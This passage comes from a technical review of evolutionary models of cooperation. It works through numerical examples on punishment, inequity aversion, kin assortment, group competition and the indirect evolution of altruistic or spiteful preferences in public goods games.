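In one of the paper's examples, all four combinations of type and action earn the same when exactly half the population cooperates. If more than half cooperate, the other-regarding type takes over and everyone ends up cooperating, while if fewer do, the assurance type takes over and cooperation disappears. In another example, other-regarding cooperators can coexist with assurance players who don't cooperate. The payoffs imply that cooperators then make up a third of the population. This mix of cooperators and non-cooperators couldn't arise in a population made up of only one of the three types.

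A further example shows why the overall share of cooperators can mislead.

| Type and action | Payoff with a cooperator | Payoff with a non-cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, doesn't cooperate | 13 | 4 |
| Assurance, doesn't cooperate | 7 | 6 |
| Assurance, cooperates | 12 | 5 |
| Other-regarding, cooperates | 13.5 | 3 |

Two populations each start with 60 per cent of people cooperating. In the first, the cooperators are other-regarding and the rest are assurance players. The cooperators earn 9.3 on average and the others earn 6.6, so cooperation spreads to everyone. In the second, the cooperators are assurance players and the rest see a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperators earn 9.2 on average and the others earn 9.4, so cooperation declines until half the population cooperates, and then stays at that level.

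These payoffs measure how much each type values an outcome, not what it gains materially. Other-regarding players spread in the model partly because they value mutual cooperation at 13.5, while assurance players value it at 12. This extra satisfaction wouldn't help them if preferences spread according to material payoffs, as in indirect evolution. Antoci and colleagues therefore show how a mix of preferences can shape behaviour when people adopt the preferences they find most rewarding, but not whether other-regarding people would persist if material payoffs determined which preferences spread.

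Wang and Szolnoki (2024), in *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, let preferences compete in a contribution game without punishment. Each player either cooperates or defects, and is either self-regarding or other-regarding. Occasionally, a player compares itself with another and may copy both that player's action and its preference. Self-regarding players tend to copy those who earn more, while other-regarding players, in the strongest version, tend to copy those whose companions earn more. Contributions from self-regarding and other-regarding cooperators can have different multipliers.

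For a large, randomly mixed population in groups of four, Wang and Szolnoki's formulas imply that self-regarding cooperators survive against self-regarding defectors only if their multiplier is above 4, while other-regarding cooperators need a multiplier above 2. At a multiplier of 2.5, for example, each unit contributed returns 0.625 to every member. A self-regarding defector who copies a cooperator therefore loses 0.375 per unit, while an other-regarding cooperator who copies a defector reduces each companion's return by 0.625 per unit. Players sometimes switch to a strategy that looks worse to them, but less often when the loss is larger, so more defectors turn into cooperators than the reverse. At the running example's multiplier of 1.6, more cooperators turn into defectors, and everyone ends up defecting.

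In this model, making some contributions less productive can also increase cooperation. If the multiplier is 2.5 for other-regarding cooperators and 3 for self-regarding ones, the population cycles. The more productive self-regarding cooperators displace the other-regarding ones, defectors displace the self-regarding cooperators, and other-regarding cooperators then displace the defectors. If the multiplier for self-regarding cooperators falls to 2.2, they can no longer displace the other-regarding cooperators, who take over the population, and everyone contributes. Simulations on a grid, where players interact only with their neighbours, showed a similar effect.

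The self-regarding cooperators act much like second-order free riders do under punishment. They contribute, but they crowd out the people who keep defection in check. The comparison has limits, because it is hard to see why the same contribution should produce more when the giver has a different motive. The result also depends on players sometimes copying people who are doing worse by their own standards. If they never did, self-regarding defectors and other-regarding cooperators would not copy each other, and other-regarding cooperators would lose their advantage at multipliers between 2 and 4.

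## Can other-regarding preferences spread when they are rare?

In the running example, people who give 20 and punish at k = 0.25 earn more than defectors only once they make up 45 per cent of a large population. A new preference starts with one or a few carriers, far below that share. Hetzer and Sornette nevertheless conclude that, given enough time, disadvantageous inequity aversion always invades a self-regarding population and comes to dominate it. They support this third main result with a calculation about a single newcomer and with a simulation. In both, the newcomer competes with the three other members of its group, so it starts as a quarter of the population it competes in.

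### One newcomer among self-regarding residents

The calculation begins with n − 1 self-regarding residents who contribute the lowest amount they can live on. In the running example they punish at 1/15, the own-payoff threshold. The newcomer is averse to disadvantageous inequity and punishes at 0.25. With probability p it gives less than the residents, and with probability 1 − p it gives more by the same amount. Hetzer and Sornette find that the newcomer outperforms the residents if

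p > (n − 2)(g − 1) / (2 − 3g + n(2g − 1))

With n = 4 and g = 1.6, the right side is 1.2/6, or 0.2. The article uses one minus this bound as the newcomer's chance of outperforming the residents in each period. That would be 80 per cent, but the article prints 82. The difference arises because the equation behind the bound also adds (n − g)/r to the denominator, where r is the punishment efficiency. At r = 3, this lowers the bound to 0.176 and gives 82 per cent. The printed formula omits this term, so its bound is sufficient at any punishment efficiency.

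Each figure is the share of possible values of p at which the newcomer wins. It equals the newcomer's chance of winning only if every value of p is equally likely, and nothing in the model makes that true. A newcomer that nearly always gives more than the residents has a p close to zero and loses, while one that nearly always gives less wins.

The bound also depends on an odd comparison. The table shows the outcome in the running example when the newcomer's contribution differs from the residents' by one unit.

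| Newcomer gives | Change for the newcomer | Change for each resident | Newcomer minus the three residents combined | Newcomer minus the average resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 less | 0 | −0.47 | +1.4 | +0.47 |
| 1 more | −1.35 | −0.35 | −0.3 | −1 |

Hetzer and Sornette use the measure in the fourth column, which compares one player's loss with the sum of three players' losses. Elsewhere in their model, they measure success by a player's lead over the average group-mate, as in the last column. By that measure, a newcomer who gives one unit more falls one unit behind, and has to give less than the residents more than 68% of the time (p > 0.68), rather than more than 18%.

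A newcomer who gives less than everyone else never uses its stronger propensity to punish, because the rule allows punishment only of people who gave less than the punisher. A self-regarding newcomer who gave equally little would gain the same lead over the residents. Suppose the cost of living is 3, so that the residents each give 5 and just get by. If the newcomer gives 4, it still makes 3 after punishment, while each resident makes 2.53 and can't cover its costs. The newcomer wins by being less cooperative than the self-regarding residents. In a laboratory, where the floor is zero, it couldn't undercut them, because contributions can't go below zero.

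The newcomer also wins this way only if the population is small. When k is 1/15, undercutting doesn't change the newcomer's own earnings, so it wouldn't help against thousands of competitors in other groups.

Hetzer and Sornette then argue that a type with a better than even chance of growing will eventually make up half the group, and will then take over however much its members contribute. The second step nearly holds in the running example. If two fairness-minded members each give one unit more than the other two, all four lose 0.7, so the generous pair only ties. If the pair gives less than the others, it gets ahead. Growing from one member to two is less certain. Even with an 82 per cent chance of growing at each step, a lone newcomer would disappear 18 per cent of the time before a second member appeared. The conclusion therefore depends on mutation supplying new carriers until one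 succeeds.

### Six contests in the simulation

The companion simulation lets contributions, punishment and preferences change together instead of holding p fixed. Hetzer and Sornette matched disadvantageous inequity aversion against each of the six other preferences. In every contest, all agents started with the rival preference, so disadvantageous inequity aversion could enter only by mutation. When an agent died, its replacement took one of the two preferences at random, with odds that depended on each type's share of the survivors' wealth. Each contest consisted of 128 runs with one group of four agents, for a total of 512 agents.

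Disadvantageous inequity aversion came to dominate in all six contests. Hetzer and Sornette attribute its success to its carriers being richer on average, changing their behaviour less erratically and living longer. In groups that contained both self-regarding and fairness-minded agents, the fairness-minded agents tended to earn more than they had to consume, while the self-regarding agents tended to earn less. Their greater wealth gave fairness-minded agents more influence over the traits of newborn agents, and their longer lives meant they were replaced less often.

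These reasons are linked. Hetzer and Sornette attribute the higher earnings to the steadier behaviour, and the steadier behaviour follows from the rule for changing. Dissatisfied agents change at random, and at k = 0.25 a player who gives more or less than an otherwise uniform group earns less than the others, so a change in either direction is costly. Self-regarding agents make such changes whenever their earnings dip. Fairness-minded agents compare themselves with the average of their group-mates. At that level of punishment, if all four contributions differ, only the highest contributor can be dissatisfied on fairness grounds, because each of the others has either earned more or contributed less than the average group-mate.

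Staying put can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that never changed would remain at the starting point, with no contribution and no punishment. The winners stand out because they change often where punishment is weak and less often where it is strong. But other rules could produce that pattern without any concern for fairness. A self-regarding agent that undid every change that lowered its earnings would also settle down, and it would be a more plausible model of self-interest than one that responds to each loss with another random step. A contest against such an agent would show how much of the result comes from the preference and how much from the learning rule.

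The simulation shares the calculation's other limitation, because each run contains a single group. An agent's rivals are therefore always its group-mates, and a mutant needs only one more of its kind to reach half the population. The contests are good evidence that disadvantageous inequity aversion does well under those conditions, but they don't show how it could spread in a large population that keeps mixing.

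### Meeting one's own kind

Other models start with behaviour instead of preferences, and describe how people who contribute or punish, for whatever reason, could increase from small numbers. One way is for them to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Relatives live near one another and tend to share traits, so a rare cooperator may have other cooperators in their group.

Let ρ be the chance that a companion is of a player's own type because of such a tie, with all other companions drawn at random. In the running example without punishment, a rare contributor earns 8 + 24ρ and the surrounding defectors earn 20, so contributing spreads if ρ is above 0.5. A moralist starts to give at the same value of the degree of morality, because a moralist imagines companions copying their choice, and companions who share a player's type actually do make the same choice. Rare punishers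 with k = 0.25 need a higher ρ because they must pay to punish every companion who isn't like them. They earn −7 + 39ρ, which exceeds 20 only if ρ is above 0.69.

If groups later become mixed enough that ρ drops below 0.5, plain contributors lose their gains, because their advantage over defectors is 24ρ − 12 however common they are. Punishers can keep their gains, because once nearly everybody punishes, defectors earn less than punishers even if groups form at random.

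*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) describes the same sequence without punishment, in a game where the benefit appears only if enough people contribute. In one case, a band of eight needs at least four hunters to make a kill, and everyone shares the meat. Each hunter's payoff is 2 if the hunt succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. Those who stay behind each get 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

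A lone hunter always fails, so hunting can't spread when it is rare and groups form at random. But a person whose participation decides the outcome gets 2 by hunting and 0 by staying behind. With these payoffs, once about 30 per cent of a randomly mixing population hunts, these decisive situations are common enough for hunting to increase until it levels off at about 47 per cent. If bands consist largely of relatives, hunting can grow from almost nothing to above the 30 per cent threshold, and it persists after bands of strangers replace the family bands.

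In another case, a band needs five hunters and a failed hunt costs 1. Cooperation among strangers would then require a hunter to be decisive more than a third of the time, but in random groups of eight a hunter is decisive at most 29 per cent of the time. Cooperation therefore disappears if the ties between group members weaken too much, and strengthening them slightly doesn't restore it. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both family ties, which allow it to start, and benefits that require several contributors, which allow it to continue among strangers.

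The paper supports the historical part of its argument with archaeological estimates of how far early humans moved materials. The distances grew from about 13 kilometres before 1.6 million years ago to hundreds of kilometres after 130,000 years ago. This is consistent with a widening circle of contacts, but it doesn't show that cooperation arose in the earlier period. The model also takes the strength of family ties as given.

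### Punishing only in company

Punishers might also succeed without close relatives in their group if the group stays together. Roberts (2013) points out in *When Punishment Pays* that in repeated games, a punished defector may start cooperating, and the punisher shares the benefit.

Suppose one member of a group of four gives 20 and punishes the other three at k = 0.25. In the first round this member earns −7 and the others earn 13 each. If the fine of 15 leads the others to give from then on, everyone earns 32 in each later round. After four rounds the punisher has earned 89, which is more than the 80 earned by each member of a group where nobody ever gives, but less than the 109 earned by each of its own group-mates. Punishing can therefore spread if success depends on earnings across the whole population, but not if it depends on beating one's group-mates. By contrast, Hetzer and Sornette's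 newcomer gains only a lead over its group-mates by undercutting.

In larger groups, a lone punisher has more people to punish and may never recover the cost. Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, assume this and have punishers coordinate. Their groups have 18 members and last 25 periods on average. At the start, punishers incur a small cost to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish defectors. Otherwise, they do neither and lose only the cost of the signal. Four punishers acting together also incur a quarter of the total cost that one would incur alone to impose the same penalty.

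In the running example, waiting lets punishers spread from a much smaller share of the population. With k at 0.15, one punisher's fine of 9 is less than the 12 a defector saves, but two punishers' fines add up to 18. We assume that self-regarding members can see who is ready to punish, and give only when defecting would cost them more. Punishers who always give and always punish then need 35 per cent of the population to gain ground. If they hold back unless a second punisher is present, and signalling costs 1 unit, they need only 3 per cent. They need no minimum share if companions have about a 3 per cent chance of sharing a type through kinship.

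Boyd and colleagues' full model is less favourable to punishers, because non-punishers ignore signals until someone has punished them. When groups form at random, rare punishers still fail, because signalling is costly and they usually find no partners. With a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, they can invade if the total benefit of a cooperative act is four times its cost and each punisher requires no more than three other punishers. A group then needs only four punishers among its 18 members, and it achieves about two thirds of the gains available under higher quorums. If the benefit is only twice the cost, rare punishers can't invade at that relatedness. The running example's multiplier of 1.6 is lower still, although its groups are also much smaller.

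Second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, don't drive these punishers out. In a group with exactly the required number of punishers, any punisher who stopped would end the punishment and lose the benefits of cooperation. This protection requires a signal that lowers the sender's payoff enough to keep out people who would announce that they will punish and then leave the work to others.

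Experiments suggest that groups can learn this kind of coordination. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran series of ten-person groups in which the effect of punishment depended on how many members joined in. Participants could write to one another, and each group either received written advice from its predecessor or included some of the predecessor's members. Coordinated punishment of defectors developed over successive groups. This supports the idea that coordination can spread by teaching, though players who can exchange messages can coordinate more easily than the rare punishers in the model.

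### Staying out of the game

Letting people stay out for a safe income can also end universal defection, because contributors can do well in the small groups that remain once most people have withdrawn.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, explain how contributors can earn more on average even though they earn less than the defectors in every group. In their example, the multiplier is 5 and each contribution is 1. In a group of eight contributors and two defectors, contributors earn 3 and defectors earn 4. In a group of two contributors and eight defectors, contributors earn 0 and defectors earn 1. Defectors earn 1 more in both groups, but contributors average 2.4 across the two groups and defectors average 1.6, because most contributors are in the better group.

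Contributors lose this advantage because defectors return as groups grow. Over a full cycle, no strategy earns more on average than the income from staying out. In the running example, where the multiplier is 1.6, contributors appear only in brief bursts.

The option of staying out can also help punishers maintain cooperation. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a later model by Hauert and others that combines this option with punishment. Punishers can then increase from small numbers, whereas without the option they can take over a population of defectors only through a long run of luck.

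Suppose a player who stays out earns 25 in the running example. Defectors earn 20, so people withdraw until hardly anyone plays. If two punishers then meet, they have nobody to punish and earn 32 each, so joining becomes attractive. By the time full groups form again, punishers may be common enough to resist defectors. But if defectors join at the same time, a punisher who meets one in a group of two earns only 11, and joining beats staying out only if more than two thirds of the other players are punishers.

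This route also depends on which strategies a modeller allows. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let players fund a pool that punishes defectors, a pool that punishes contributors, both or neither. When players couldn't see which pools existed before deciding whether to contribute, adding the pool against contributors reduced cooperation by about 6 per cent. The players who funded it never became common, but they helped defectors replace contributors.

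When players could see the pools, the population settled into a stable mixture of a minority who funded punishment of defectors and a majority who contributed only where such a pool existed. By García and Traulsen's formula, with their standard values, the funders make up about 23 per cent of the population, enough for 73 per cent of groups to have a pool. The option of staying out was no longer necessary, because conditional contributors earn the same as other defectors when there is no pool and so can accumulate by chance. The first funders then meet players who will contribute in response.

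When the same people meet repeatedly, staying out can also serve as a punishment. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022), successful strategies cooperate after everyone has cooperated and respond to defection by withdrawing or defecting for a few rounds. In groups of three, a population that began as defectors reached a cooperation rate of about 94 per cent. For groups of four, the formulas imply that such strategies can sustain cooperation with a multiplier of at least 1.33, whereas the main cooperative strategy for compulsory repeated games needs at least 1.6. But players must meet again and remember what happened, which the strangers in Hetzer and Sornette's model don't do.

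### Competition between groups

Punishers can also increase if groups with many of them displace other groups. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson simulated this in 2003, and the tutorial *Model 11* reconstructs their model. The model has 128 groups, which have four members each in the tutorial's version. One group starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. People usually copy successful members of their own group and occasionally members of another. Sometimes two groups compete, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a group of punishers always beats a group of defectors.

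Competition between groups is slow, so it can outweigh selection within groups only if that selection is weak. Punishment weakens selection against contributors who punish. In the tutorial, a group without punishers gives a defector a payoff of 1 and a contributor 0.8, and this gap of 0.2 persists however rare defectors become. In a group of two punishers, one contributor who doesn't punish and one defector, each punisher gets 0.75, the other contributor 0.8 and the defector 0.6. The defector now does worst, and the punishers are only 0.05 behind the other contributor. That gap closes when there are no defectors left to punish. An occasional victory over another group can make up for a disadvantage this small.

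Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, summarises the 2003 result that punishment and group competition together could sustain cooperation in conditions where neither could alone. Cooperation increased with the severity of punishment and the frequency of group contests, and decreased with the cost of punishing. It was harder to sustain if punishers incurred a fixed cost even when nobody defected.

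In this model, punishers are rare in the population but common in their own group. The simulation starts after chance has already produced a group made up entirely of punishers, which is more plausible for a group of four than for a group of forty. The model explains how punishment could spread from one group to others, but not how it became common in the first group.

The outcome may also depend on what makes a group win. In the 2003 model, it depends on the number of cooperators, as it might in war. But *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that groups can also compete without violence, for example when people imitate prestigious groups or migrate between groups. If the more prosperous group wins, punishment can put a group at a disadvantage. In the running example with k = 0.25, average earnings vary with the number of punishers as follows if the other members never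 give.

| Punishers in the group | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 32 |

A group with three punishers has far more contributors than a group of defectors but is poorer. Cooney finds a related effect in a mathematical version of the 2003 model. When groups win by having higher average payoffs, harsher punishment can at first lower the population's long-run payoff, and raises it only once punishment is severe enough. Competition over wealth thus favours a group that has eliminated defection, but it can also favour a group of defectors over one that is still punishing defection.

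## Does selection on preferences favour self-regard, other-regard or a mixture?

In most models of how cooperation starts, people contribute, punish or stay out by habit, and the more successful habits spread. If people instead choose what to do in each group, selection acts on their preferences. A preference affects its holder's earnings by changing what the holder does, and it may also change what others do if they know about it. Most of the disagreement about which preferences spread comes from different assumptions about whether people know each other's preferences.

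### How a costly preference can pay

Güth and Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Their example, according to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), was a two-player game in which players knew each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) applied the approach to people who retaliate when harmed, even though retaliation can't undo the damage, and found that they can be more successful than others.

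In the running example, a member who always gives 20 and is known to punish at k = 0.25 makes three self-regarding companions give 20 as well, and so earns 32 without spending anything on punishment. A self-regarding player earns 32 only in a group that includes a punisher, and 20 otherwise. Known punishers therefore have an advantage of 12 × (1 − x)³ when they make up a share x of the population, which is positive even when they are very rare.

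Ill will can pay in the same way. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns

(10 − y/2) × x − x²

Two self-regarding people each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's earnings from their own when choosing their effort. If both know this, the spiteful person raises their effort to 4.52, and the other cuts back to 3.87 because fishing is less rewarding when the other person fishes more. The spiteful person then earns 16.02, which is 0.02 more than without spite, and the other earns 14.98. If the other person hadn't known about the spite and had stayed at 4, the spiteful person would have chosen 4.5 and earned 15.75, which is 0.25 less than without spite.

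Spite this strong can't take over the whole population, because two spiteful people earn only 14.81 each when they meet. The two types earn the same when about 13 per cent of the population is spiteful. Among preferences that put a fixed weight λ on the other person's earnings, the stable weight is −0.2. At that weight, each extra unit of effort by one person makes the other cut back by 0.2 units. A population with this preference earns 15.63 per person, less than the 16 that self-regarding people earn.

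Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the direction of the response determines the result. Actions are strategic substitutes if people do less when others do more, as in the lake. They are strategic complements if people do more when others do more, as in a team where one person's work makes another's more productive. Let s be the amount by which a unit of the other's effort changes the return on one's own effort, which is −0.5 in the lake. The stable weight is then

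λ = s / (2 − s)

The stable weight on the other person's payoff is negative for substitutes, positive for complements and zero when neither person's effort affects the return on the other's. With s = 0.5, for example, it is about 0.33. When efforts are complements, a known altruist works harder, the other person responds by working harder too, and the altruist gains more from this response than they lose through their own extra effort. Bester and Güth allowed only for self-interest and altruism, and later work by Bolle and by Possajennikov added spite.

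In the plain contribution game, self-regarding players give nothing no matter what their companions do, so visible altruism does not lead them to contribute. A lone altruist who gives 20 earns 8, while self-regarding people in other groups earn 20.

Punishment turns contributions into a kind of complement, because a low contributor faces more punishment when others give more. Even so, one generous member may not be enough to make the others give more. Suppose all four members punish lower contributors out of habit, as Hetzer and Sornette assume, and three self-regarding members give 5 while the fourth always gives 20. If one of the three gives an extra unit, that member loses 0.6 on the contribution, saves 3k in punishment from the generous member and spends 2k punishing the other two. This pays only if k exceeds 0.6, far more than the 0.25 at which Hetzer and Sornette's fairness-minded populations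 settled. The rule that complements favour altruism assumes smooth payoffs, but under Hetzer and Sornette's punishment rule the cost of withholding another unit jumps once a member gives less than a companion.

### Recognising one's own kind

When preferences are visible, people can also cooperate selectively. Suppose some people in the running example are parochial altruists, who put a weight λ on the earnings of companions who share their preference and none on anyone else's. Giving a unit costs a parochial altruist 0.6 and brings each fellow altruist 0.4. Giving is therefore worthwhile to them if λ is above 0.5 in a group with three fellow altruists, above 0.75 with two and above 1.5 with one.

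If λ is between 0.5 and 0.75, parochial altruists give only in groups made up entirely of parochial altruists, where they earn 32. Elsewhere they give nothing and earn 20, so they never do worse than self-regarding people. When groups form at random, their advantage is 12x³, where x is their share of the population. This is always positive, but tiny when they are rare. At a share of 1 per cent, a parochial altruist has a one in a million chance of being grouped only with other parochial altruists.

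If λ is between 0.75 and 1, parochial altruists also give when the group contains one outsider. The three altruists then earn 24 each and the outsider earns 44. The altruists' advantage over self-regarding people becomes 12x² × (1 − 2x), which is positive when x is below a half and negative when it is above, so the population settles at half parochial altruists and half self-regarding people. These more generous altruists spread faster when rare than less generous ones, but they end up permanently supporting free riders.

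Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied selective cooperation in two-player games with a limited number of actions. According to Alger and Weibull, Dekel et al. allowed any preference over the outcomes and found that if preferences are visible, only efficient behaviour can be stable. Behaviour is efficient here if it gives both players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. If a population's behaviour is less efficient, newcomers can act as existing members do when they meet them, and get higher payoffs when they meet each other.

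With fewer possible preferences, visibility can lead to a mixture that lowers everyone's payoff. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a game in which two aggressive players lose 1 each, two peaceful players gain 2 each, and an aggressive player gains 4 against a peaceful one, who gets nothing. Two self-regarding players are each aggressive two thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. Someone known to be always aggressive earns 4 against a self-regarding player, whose best response is to be peaceful. Always-aggressive players therefore spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, and everyone then earns about 0.15 on average. Banerjee and Weibull (1995) showed that a mixture of this kind is stable if the only other type is unconditionally peaceful.

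Preferences may be only partly visible. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, even a small chance of learning the other player's preferences for certain can destabilise an equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden. But *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that signals that reveal almost nothing have no such effect, however often people receive them. The running example suggests that this is because parochial altruists who occasionally recognise all their companions for certain can give on those occasions and lose nothing otherwise. If they have only a vague hint, they will give to many groups of defectors.

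### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see a newcomer's preferences, a rare newcomer can't change how others behave. It can only respond to their behaviour, and the self-regarding response earns the most. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Ely and Yilankaya (2001) both reached this conclusion. Alger and Weibull state the conditions: preferences are hidden, the population is very large and people meet at random. Self-regard is then stable against every preference that leads to different behaviour, and self-regarding newcomers can invade a population with any such preference.

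In the running example, selection removes other-regarding preferences only if they are strong enough to produce costly giving. An altruist with λ = 0.4 cares about others but gives nothing, so they earn as much as a self-regarding person and selection doesn't remove them.

Hidden preferences also make it harder to escape a bad convention, such as everyone hunting hare in the stag hunt, because rare newcomers who prefer the better convention can't recognise one another and switch together.

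The result changes if people tend to meet their own type. Suppose that everyone in the fishing population puts in effort y and a rare newcomer puts in x. With probability ρ, the newcomer's partner is of the same type and also puts in x. Otherwise the partner puts in y. The newcomer earns on average

(1 − ρ) × (earnings from x against y) + ρ × (earnings from x against x)

A moralist with degree of morality κ imagines that the other person might copy them, and so maximises the same expression with κ in place of ρ. If κ equals ρ, moralists already choose the effort that earns the most by this measure, so a newcomer who acts differently earns less. This is why, in Alger and Weibull's theory, the stable degree of morality equals the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type.

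If ρ is 0.25, moralists with κ = 0.25 choose an effort of 3.81 and earn 16.33. A rare newcomer who chooses 4 earns only 16.29 on average, because a quarter of the time it meets someone who overfishes too. A newcomer who chooses 3.6 earns only 16.28, because three quarters of the time its restraint benefits someone who shows less restraint. Selection can therefore favour three different preferences in the same lake, depending on what people know and whom they meet.

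| Preferences | Who meets whom | Stable preference | Effort | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Random | Self-regard | 4 | 16 |
| Hidden | Own type with probability 0.25 | Morality, κ = 0.25 | 3.81 | 16.33 |
| Visible | Random | Spite, λ = −0.2 | 4.17 | 15.63 |

The most that two people can earn each is 16.67, at an effort of 3.33.

In the plain contribution game, morality leads people to give only if its degree, κ, is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.3, people with a κ of 0.3 contribute nothing, so selection acts on them just as it does on people with no morality. The theory predicts a degree of morality, but behaviour in one linear game isn't enough to identify it.

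### Altruism, spite or a split

In the games considered so far, actions were substitutes, complements or neither. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, study a contribution game that moves smoothly between these cases. If n players contribute m₁ to mₙ, the amount of the public good is

G = [(m₁^(1−σ) + … + mₙ^(1−σ)) / n]^(1/(1−σ))

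The parameter σ measures complementarity. At σ = 0, G is the average contribution, so one person's money can fully replace another's. As σ rises, the smallest contribution matters more, and for very large σ it alone determines G. If two people contribute 1 and 4, for example, G is 2.5 at σ = 0 and 2.25 at σ = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as σ grows. Player i earns

πᵢ = G^a − mᵢ^b / b

where a is between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before, and b is at least 1. If b is above 1, each extra unit contributed costs more than the one before.

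Each player maximises their own earnings plus λ times the sum of the others' earnings. Everyone in a group knows everyone's λ, and the players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their contribution given the others'. Groups form at random in a large population. People imitate those who earn more, and occasionally someone's λ changes slightly. If the new value earns more than the prevailing one, it replaces it, and the population moves in small steps until it comes to rest at

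λ* = (a + σ − 1) / (n(b − a) + a + σ − 1)

The table shows the results for pairs with a = 0.5 and b = 1. For comparison, two self-regarding people would each contribute 0.063 and earn 0.188. They would earn the most, 0.25 each, if both contributed 0.25.

| σ | λ* | Contribution at λ* | Earnings at λ* | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.207 | Everyone stays mildly altruistic |
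| 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.035 | 0.152 | Everyone stays spiteful |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.007 | 0.076 | The population splits |

The resting point is positive when σ is above 1 − a, here 0.5. When someone contributes more, the good becomes more plentiful, which makes a partner's contribution less valuable, but complementarity also makes that contribution more productive. If σ is above 1 − a, the gain in productivity is larger, so partners respond by contributing more and altruists do better. If σ is below 1 − a, partners respond by contributing less. Spiteful people then do better, because when they hold back, their partners contribute more.

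With σ = 0.1, the population moves towards a weight of −0.67 but can't stay there, because people who are slightly more or slightly less spiteful both earn more than the rest. The formulas imply the following outcomes for someone whose partner has this usual weight. The last three columns are in thousandths.

| Person's λ | Person contributes | Partner contributes | Person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
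| −0.77 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 77.1 |
| −0.67 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 |
| −0.57 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 81.3 |

A more spiteful person almost stops contributing, and the partner nearly doubles their own contribution to compensate. A less spiteful person contributes almost three times as much as before. The partner takes advantage by cutting back, but the good is so scarce that the extra supply is worth more to the contributor than it costs. Either way, one person ends up providing nearly all of the good. When contributions are close substitutes and costs don't rise steeply, this arrangement works better than both contributing a little. As a result, one population separates into groups with different traits, which then move further apart, a process biologists call evolutionary branching.

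In this example, branching requires σ to be below about 0.19 and costs to be nearly constant. Under the formulas, it cannot occur at any σ once b reaches 1.25. If each unit costs noticeably more than the last, the total cost is too high when one person does all the work. In the simpler game that Bester and Güth used, Cheikbossian and Peña find that branching requires s to be below −2, far outside the range economists usually consider.

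Cheikbossian and Peña simulated 5,000 people over 20,000 generations and found that groups with different preferences continued to coexist after the split. But they could not work out mathematically where the groups end up or whether they all last. The result also depends on preferences changing in small steps. With the same values of a, b and σ, a single person with a λ close to −1 can invade a self-regarding population, because their partner provides the good alone. If those were the only two types, the formulas imply the population would settle at about 72 per cent self-regarding people and 28 per cent who contribute almost nothing, without ever passing through −0.67.

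Larger groups bring preferences closer to self-regard and make a split less likely. The table gives λ* for the same values of a and b.

| σ | Pairs | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.67, then a split | −0.25, then a split | −0.09 |

In a large group, one person's preferences have little effect on what the others do, so an unusual preference brings little benefit. The value of σ below which preferences branch falls from 0.19 in pairs to 0.14 in groups of four and 0.08 in groups of ten. In a simulation with σ = 0.16, preferences branched in pairs but not in groups of four.

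These outcomes don't fit a choice between defection and coordination. In Hetzer and Sornette's coordination regime, many contribution levels can last, and the starting point determines which one a population reaches. In Cheikbossian and Peña's model, preferences move to the same λ* from any starting point, and each λ* produces one contribution level. The whole population becomes more or less altruistic together, so there is no minimum share of altruists to reach. When the population splits, givers and free riders coexist because each type does well when matched with the other, whereas in a coordination game each type does best among its own kind.

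### What known preferences contribute

In this model, selection departs from self-regard only when people know one another's preferences. If λ were hidden, a partner couldn't respond to it, and in a large, randomly mixing population selection would favour λ = 0 at every value of σ. The split would disappear too. Cheikbossian and Peña show that if selection acted directly on contributions instead of preferences, the population would settle at a single contribution level, because each player's earnings have only one peak as their own contribution varies. An earlier model by Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback did produce a split in contributions, but only by assuming that each extra unit costs less to contribute than the one before, which Cheikbossian and Peña consider unrealistic for most human activities.

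People rarely know exactly how much a stranger cares about them, but they may not need to. Alger points out that biologists have studied players who use a rule to adjust their effort to the other's last effort until both efforts settle. In Bester and Güth's game, an altruistic or spiteful person follows such a rule in responding to the other's effort, so the final efforts satisfy the same equations. Neighbours who share an irrigation system for years could therefore behave as if they knew one another's preferences. The strangers in Hetzer and Sornette's experiments, who choose simultaneously and meet once, are much closer to the case of hidden preferences. For them, indirect evolution supports self-regard unless people tend to meet their own type.

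### Choosing one's companions

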